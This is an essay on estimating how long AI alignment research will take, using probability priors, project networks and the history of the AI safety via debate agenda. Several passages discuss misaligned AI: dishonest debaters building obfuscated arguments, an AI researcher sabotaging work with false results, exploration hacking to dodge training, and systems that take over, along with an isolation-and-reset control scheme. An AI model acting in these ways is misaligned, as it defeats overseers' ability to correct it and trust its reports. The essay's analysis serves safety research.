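Cotton-Barratt, in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, considers problems where people don't know even roughly how much effort a solution needs. The proposed test is that no tenfold range of effort has more than a 30% chance of containing the answer. Cotton-Barratt then suggests treating equal ratios of effort as equally likely. If the solution needs at least *x* and at most *y* units of effort, the chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is

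ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

Suppose a problem needs between 1 and 10,000 years of work, and each doubling of the time spent adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Ten years of work then give a 25% chance, and a hundred years give 50%. If the first ten years fail, the chance of success in the next ten is 10%. Raising the upper limit to 100,000 years lowers this only to 7.5%, so the guess about the limit has a modest effect early on. It matters more near the end, where the model implies that a team that had failed for 9,999 years would be certain to succeed in the next, which is not believable.

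Cotton-Barratt names cases where the method fails. A project might need a breakthrough of unknown difficulty plus 1,000 units of routine work, so it cannot succeed with less than 1,000 units. Or people may already know a slow method that is sure to work, which creates a spike in the probability of success at the amount of work it needs. The formula also assumes that a solution exists. If the chance of this is *p*, Cotton-Barratt multiplies the value of the work by *p* and sees little practical need to model how *p* changes. That is adequate for deciding what to do today, but a long plan also needs to account for changes in *p*. In the example above, if *p* starts at 50%, it falls to 33% after a hundred years of failure.

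#### A chance taken from similar problems

Davidson keeps the falling chance but replaces Laplace's optimistic start. The planner sets the chance of success in the first trial at 1/*N* and chooses a number *v*, which determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. After *n* failures, the next trial succeeds with probability

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* = 2 and *v* = 1. Davidson prefers a value of *v* between 0.5 and 1 and takes *N* from four reference classes, which are groups of cases that resemble the goal in some respect. One contains ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. Davidson lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years, and allows for the failures missing from the list. The other classes are technologies that fields are trying to build now, developments that transformed work and society, and Bergal's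 conjectures. Davidson considers all the resulting arguments fairly weak and settles on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300.

This central figure gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting trials by the growth in researchers or computing power raises the estimate, because both were expanding quickly. After weighting several versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson estimates 8% overall, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

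A reader quoted in *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that research has no clear first trial, let alone one whose chance of success bears on all later trials. Davidson agrees that a series of identical trials is unrealistic but argues that the results depend mainly on the inputs. As a check, Davidson modelled AGI as several steps in sequence. The yearly chance of AGI was much lower at first, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the simpler model's. The check covered only a few kinds of sequence, all of which left open how many steps remained.

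Davidson's method deliberately ignores evidence about how close researchers are to the goal. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term chances too high, because the AI systems of the time fell far short of AGI. Since then, such evidence has raised estimates instead, as in the AI Futures Project's much higher chances for 2027. Davidson intended the 8% as a starting point to be updated with this evidence, and a planner who used it as a forecast would have missed most of what people have learned since.

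#### How far the methods disagree

The table applies each method to the same problem. One team has worked for ten or a hundred years without reaching its goal, and the planner wants to know the team's chance of success in the next ten years.

| Method | After 10 years without success | After 100 years without success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant chance, from conjectures | 6% | 6% |
| Laplace's rule, yearly trials | 48% | 9% |
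| Even spread over 1 to 10,000 years of work | 10% | 2% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 100, *v* = 1 | 8% | 5% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 300, *v* = 1 | 3% | 2% |

The methods disagree most about young problems, where there is little evidence yet to correct the starting assumption. Young problems are also where an undrawn route matters most to a planner. After a century of failure the estimates are closer, because all but the constant rate have fallen towards what that record supports.

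All of them extrapolate from past effort, so they can fail when the search method changes. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August that Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Many mathematicians described such results as a phase transition in what AI can do. A century of failed human attempts is weaker evidence about a problem once a different kind of solver starts working on it. Counting trials by computing power instead of years corrects for a larger effort, but not for a better method.

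The "some other route" branch has the same weakness. If a new tool let the team in the example project find a new route every two years instead of every twenty, the mean time to success would fall from 19 years to 5.7, even though routes A and B would be as hard as before.

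## Alignment agendas drawn as networks

A team can keep searching for new routes unless something else ends the project first. In alignment research, that could be an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. An entry to an essay contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy models this as a race and simulates whether the alignment research or such a system is finished first.

The essay starts from a 2021 argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who lists six things that would all have to go wrong before AI caused a catastrophe, gives each a probability and multiplies them. The calculation contains no dates, so it can't show what happens if researchers solve alignment in the meantime. The result also depends on which outcome requires every step to happen, and Nate Soares objected in 2022 that it may be safety. If each of six steps has an 80% chance, the probability of a catastrophe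 is 26% when catastrophe requires all six and 74% when safety does.

The essay keeps Carlsmith's steps and adds a duration to each. Alignment and unrelated disasters, such as a deadly pandemic, compete with these steps. Whichever comes first decides the outcome, so in GERT terms the race ends at a node with the INCLUSIVE-OR rule.

The inputs come from the author's 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. Respondents put the chance of a catastrophe from AI outside human control at 9.7%. Their median date was between 2054 and 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for solving alignment. A model that used only the medians would have alignment solved a few years too late in every run. The simulation instead draws dates at random from the answers, thousands of times, and in some runs alignment is solved first. The estimated risk falls from 9.8% to 6.7%, partly because a different disaster comes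 first in some runs.

The model solves alignment in a single step that reduces the risk of losing control of AI to zero. The author admits that alignment probably won't be solved in one step. The date of the step is a respondent's guess. The simulation contains no research agendas, failed attempts or retries, so news that a particular line of research had collapsed would not change its result.

Random dates helped alignment in this race, but they can also hurt a project. Suppose the example project has to succeed before an event that has a constant chance of occurring at any moment and takes five years on average. A success at time *t* comes first with probability *e*^(−0.2*t*). Averaging this over all runs is the same as setting *s* = −0.2 in the project's *w*-function:

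*w*(−0.2) = (0.3*e*^(−0.2) + 0.12*e*^(−0.6)) / (1 − 0.4*e*^(−0.2)) = 0.311 / 0.673 = 0.46.

With a fixed deadline of five years, the project has a 68% chance of success. A planner who replaces an uncertain deadline with its average can therefore be far too optimistic.

Other quantitative models of AI risk are Bayesian networks, in which each node is a claim that may be true or false. They show how doubt about one claim affects the others, but they usually don't include durations or retries. No one appears to have published a GERT network of an alignment agenda.

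### Debate as its inventors saw it in 2018

The debate agenda has a long enough record to test the idea of drawing an agenda as a network. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. The judge picks the system that said the most true and useful things, and each system is rewarded only for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

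A debate can settle a question too large for the judge to answer alone. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers are below a billion and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is false, at least one of the two smaller counts is false too, and Bob points to it. They repeat this for that half, and after about 30 halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. In theory, such a judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

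Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. An image classifier given six random pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one to support the right digit and one to support a wrong digit, the classifier chose the right digit over the wrong one for 88.9% of the images.

The paper has no network, probabilities or dates, but its reasons to worry and its plans for future work are enough to draw one.

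| Line of work | Difficulty foreseen in 2018 | What the paper suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The proofs assume unlimited computing power for the debaters and no errors by the judge. They also fail for simulations with random steps. | Build richer models. The paper leaves random steps open. |
| Human judges | People may believe whatever they want to hear. | Try several judges and a majority vote, train the judges, or keep to questions that people judge well. |
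| Training | Once both debaters are honest, they may forget how to expose lies. | Train against a pool of earlier opponents. |
| Competitiveness | Debaters may be weaker than AI trained in other ways. | Accept a delay in return for safety. |

The suggestions in the second and third rows are loops. The first three lines of work can run in parallel. They meet at an AND node because debate needs all of them. A fallback route leads to amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts for an AI system to answer.

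The AND node makes the agenda much riskier than any one of its parts. If the three lines were independent copies of the example project, each would have a 68% chance of succeeding within five years, but the chance of all three doing so would be only 32%.

### What happened next

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human judges and human debaters, who argued about physics problems. *Debate update* describes a series of weaknesses and the rule changes that fixed them. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous claim and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The team fixed this by saving a copy of the debater at the time of the claim, so that the opponent could ask the copy what it meant. Separate rules addressed vague answers, misleading implications and endless repetition. These fixes are the retries of a GERT loop, and they worked until 2020, when the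 team found a problem it could not fix.

In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains an error, but neither debater knows where. In a simplified illustration, both debaters know that a very large number is not prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest one says that it has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent can't say which without finding the factors. Checking steps at random doesn't help much either, because checking 50 steps of a 1,000-step argument with one error finds the error 5% of the time. The judge can't tell such an argument from an honest one of the same length.

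The network drawn from the 2018 paper only partly includes this obstacle. It lists unlimited computing power as an unrealistic assumption. Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had raised the general problem years before, but were themselves surprised that people could construct such arguments so often, and in ordinary language.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption that an honest debater can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Its protocols also work for systems with random steps, a case the 2018 paper left open. But the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form people could judge, which loses much of the advantage of debating only a small part.

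The next protocol restored that advantage by giving the debaters different jobs. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice splits her claim into smaller claims and Bob assigns each a probability. Alice then has to choose one and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she has hidden an error that neither of them can find, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't show that any particular one is wrong. But Bob can also defeat correct arguments that depend on very precise probabilities, so the method works only for questions with at least one stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion holds when those probabilities change slightly.

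An early preprint defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found and corrected the mistake, and a July 2026 version includes the fix.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob may object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he is right. Suppose she says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support her claim, when at most half do. She must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so if Bob checks one at random from those she counts as support, he has at least a one in four chance of catching her. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support her claim, a single misreported paper could reverse the majority, so Bob can object.

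The saving grows with each level of the argument. With five levels and 99 claims under every claim, there are about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. If every level has the sensitivity of the two-thirds example, one debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates would catch it 99% of the time. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts but nothing about how they reach them. All earlier theory made this black-box assumption, so researchers who want to do substantially better have to give it up.

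Experiments have given less clear results. The 2018 paper suggested testing debate by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, as a substitute for greater intelligence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews this work and reports that debate helps judges when the debaters know more than they do, but otherwise does not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. It also proposes using several judges, and notes that few experiments have tried this. A majority vote of judges was the 2018 paper's first remedy for biased judges, so researchers have hardly used one of the loops drawn in that paper. Bias remains a concern, as the title of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) suggests.

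*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that two AI experts who disagree should seek the truth together instead of competing. The 2018 paper considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea because they might agree on the same lie.

| Step | Place in the 2018 network |
|---|---|
| New rules for human debates, up to 2020 | Retries |
| Obfuscated arguments | Obstacle drawn only in part |
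| Doubly-efficient debate | Drawn branch: it answers a question left open |
| Prover-estimator debate | Undrawn route |
| Correction of its main theorem | Retry |
| Protocol based on sensitivity | Continuation of the undrawn route |
| Limit on black-box protocols | Undrawn obstacle |
| Cooperative protocol | Route considered and rejected |

The sorting involves judgement, since the 2018 paper mentions stating confidence levels and giving the debaters different roles, but treats an advantage for one side as a fault to remove. A branch in an old paper is also easier to recognise once we know what happened. This agenda shows that three well-informed researchers could foresee many of the difficulties and still leave out the route on which most of the later theory depends, but a single agenda can't show how often planners miss the important steps.

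### When is alignment solved?

The example project ends when a route succeeds, and nobody has to define success because the project is invented. Defining success is harder for debate. Irving and colleagues expected debate to need other methods alongside it, for example to keep an AI system reliable in unfamiliar situations. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, asks whether solving debate would solve alignment at all.

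Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, make the question manageable by choosing one use of AI. Their paper sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI researcher inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the work, for instance by producing false results. The argument needs four claims:

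1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate gives dishonest answers only rarely.
3. Continued training keeps its error rate low while the company uses it.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

All four must hold, so they meet at an AND node. If each had an independent 80% chance, the whole argument would hold in 41% of cases. Each claim would need a chance of about 91% for the whole argument to reach 70%. Buhl and colleagues don't assign such numbers, and say that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. One gap is what they call exploration hacking, an obstacle missing from the 2018 paper's list. A system might avoid trying certain winning strategies during training so that the training doesn't reinforce them.

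Others would choose a different end node. In a June 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving doubted that anyone will be able to specify precisely what a superintelligent system should want. Irving hopes instead for a training process that corrects its own errors, so that a system that starts close to good behaviour stays close.

| Source | What counts as solved |
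|---|---|
| The race simulation | The risk of losing control of AI falls to zero |
| Buhl and colleagues | Errors are rare enough for one limited use inside a company |
| Irving, in the interview with 80,000 Hours | Training keeps a system close to good behaviour as it becomes more capable |

An agenda could reach the end node in the second row many years before the one in the first row, or reach only the second. Two planners who agree about every step could therefore give very different dates for solving alignment. A planner can avoid this confusion by specifying the use and the acceptable error rate, though the network then doesn't cover other uses.

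### Failures without a second attempt

The loop in the example project assumes that the researchers survive a failed attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that building artificial superintelligence (ASI) would kill everyone, reject this assumption for alignment in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, from If Anyone Builds It. Scholars once agreed that the Sun went around the Earth, and gave up the idea only when evidence such as Jupiter's moons forced them to. With superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, the evidence against a favourite theory would be an unfriendly system that leaves no survivors. They think humanity could probably solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but without retries would very likely settle on a wrong answer even in three hundred years.

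In a network, this replaces the loop with an end node. The example project would consist of only a single attempt at route A, with its 30% chance of success.

Irving uses a hypothetical error rate to illustrate the difference between alignment and capabilities. Suppose developers fail at each in 20% of new systems. If capabilities fail, the system is weak, and the developers notice and replace it, so they need 6.25 attempts on average to get five good systems. If alignment fails, the system may take over. The chance of building five systems without an alignment failure is 33%.

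The usual reply is that researchers can learn from weaker systems and make their mistakes before mistakes become fatal. Irving says that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, argued around 2018 that good behaviour learned in training would generalise as models grew. Irving accepts that evidence from current systems matters, and that people therefore get somewhat more than one attempt, but expects that behaviour may change once systems surpass their human supervisors.

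A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose an alignment method has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is flawed, the flaw may be an ordinary one, which each test on a weaker system has a 30% chance of exposing, or a hidden one, which appears only in systems above human ability. The table gives the probability that the method is sound if no test finds a flaw.

| Share of flaws that are hidden | After 10 clean tests | After 100 clean tests |
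|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 89% | 91% |
| 40% | 71% | 71% |
| 90% | 53% | 53% |

Testing on weaker systems can remove most of the doubt if few flaws are hidden, but it barely helps if most are, however often researchers repeat it. The number of retries matters much less than the share of hidden flaws (the first column), which no test on a weaker system can measure.

Buhl and colleagues instead propose limiting the harm any failure can do. In their sketch, the AI researcher works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a report, after which the staff reset the data centre. The harm between two rounds of training is at most the loss from the worst single decision multiplied by the number of decisions. If that product is small, a failed attempt is survivable and the loop is correct. This relies on secure isolation and on a system that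 is not extremely superhuman, so it would not satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares. It could still let a planner draw loops for the earlier work and a single attempt for the last step.

### When AI does the research

The debate agenda is more than eight years old, and in June 2026 Irving put the most likely date for superintelligence two to three years away. But the agenda's past pace is a poor guide to how long the remaining work will take, because AI is speeding up research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, so a step that once took a year may now take six months, though the same speed-up also brings superintelligence closer.

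Suppose the example project must finish before the arrival of a system that needs five more years of capabilities research at the old pace. If AI doubles the speed of that research, the system arrives after two and a half years. The project's chance of finishing in time then depends on how much AI helps alignment research.

| Speed of alignment research | Work done by the deadline, at the old pace | Chance of success |
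|---|---|---|
| No faster | 2.5 years | 42% |
| 1.2 times as fast | 3 years | 59% |
| 2 times as fast | 5 years | 68% |

If both kinds of research speed up by the same factor, the chance stays at 68%. A planner therefore needs to know the ratio between the two speeds more than either speed alone.

The ratio may be unfavourable. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that alignment research, or at least some forms of it, may be especially hard to evaluate and therefore hard to hand over to AI. Irving agrees that developers can improve capabilities step by step because they can measure them, and that they can measure less in alignment. But mathematical theory may be an exception, since a computer can check a proof. Resolution, the research organisation that Irving co-founded, is therefore investing heavily in automated theory. People must still decide whether the definitions in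 a checked proof describe the systems they worry about.

Faster work can also change the probabilities. The example project has no branch for a failed attempt that looks like a success. Suppose evaluators wrongly accept 10% of failed attempts on both routes.

| Outcome | Careful evaluation | 10% of failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 70% | 64% |
| False success | 0% | 13% |
| End without success | 30% | 23% |

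The project now reports success in 77% of runs instead of 70%, but it truly succeeds less often because a team that believes it has succeeded stops trying. About one reported success in six is false. If a false success leads to the use of an unsafe system, nobody gets to try again. The mistaken theorem in the prover-estimator preprint was a harmless false success because there was time to find the error.

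### Alternatives that may fail together or need each other

In the 2018 network, amplification is the fallback for debate, but its chance of success isn't independent of debate's. Irving and colleagues describe the two as approximately equivalent and say they make similar assumptions about human judges. Irving now thinks obfuscated arguments could defeat any method in which AI systems help supervise stronger ones, including amplification and Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a model criticises answers according to written principles. A planner who left amplification's chance of success unchanged after debate failed would make the same mistake as one who left route B at 40% after its shared premise failed.

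Whether AI can successfully supervise AI also depends on how much stronger the overseen system is than its overseer. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a 2025 comparison of four oversight games found that debate did best at a given gap in ability, but that every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. If AI keeps improving, a delay on one of these routes therefore lowers the chance of success on all of them.

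Resolution spreads its work over six areas that share fewer premises: learning theory, scalable oversight (which includes debate), complexity theory, the personas that models adopt, agent foundations and philosophy. Irving doesn't expect to need success in all of them but, when asked which technique is most likely to work, named a combination of personas, learning dynamics and scalable oversight, which would compensate for one another's weaknesses.

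These two answers lead to different networks. Suppose each of the six areas has an independent 20% chance of success.

| What alignment requires | Chance |
|---|---|
| Any one area | 74% |
| Any two areas | 34% |
| Three particular areas | 0.8% |

The same set of area estimates can thus give a good chance of success or almost none, depending on the rule at the node where the areas meet. A funder would have to settle that rule before using the percentages to compare portfolios.

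### Arguments for and against drawing the network

The race essay's author thinks that people who estimate AI risk spend too much effort on the probabilities and too little on the structure that combines them. When a model is written down in full, a critic can point to a missing competitor or a wrong assumption, as Soares did with Carlsmith's model. In the author's simulation, delaying the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to solve alignment.

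Buhl and colleagues see a similar benefit in their safety case, which needs no percentages and shows what evidence is missing and how the pieces fit together. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team describes breaking the debate agenda into sub-problems precise enough that researchers can make many attempts at each and work on them in parallel. This is close to drawing a network with loops and parallel branches.

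The main objection is that the percentages would be invented. Drug developers have records of earlier trials, but no one has a record of solved alignment problems for superintelligence. The race essay had only survey answers to work from, and says some of the questions were ambiguous. It also warns that its model could be simple, compelling and wrong, because it makes specific predictions about dates. Irving expects people to disagree about timelines perhaps even a week before someone trains a superintelligent system. Yudkowsky and Soares have a deeper objection, because they think the lack of retries matters more than the lack of time. For them, a network that estimates how long alignment will take leaves out the main difficulty unless it also shows which failures are final.

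Funders can support several agendas without such estimates. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million, with another $52 million depending on hiring and computing needs, which are easier to observe than the probability that a line of research will work. The grant is meant to pay for progress towards alignment or evidence of why it is hard, so showing that a route is unworkable would count as a result.
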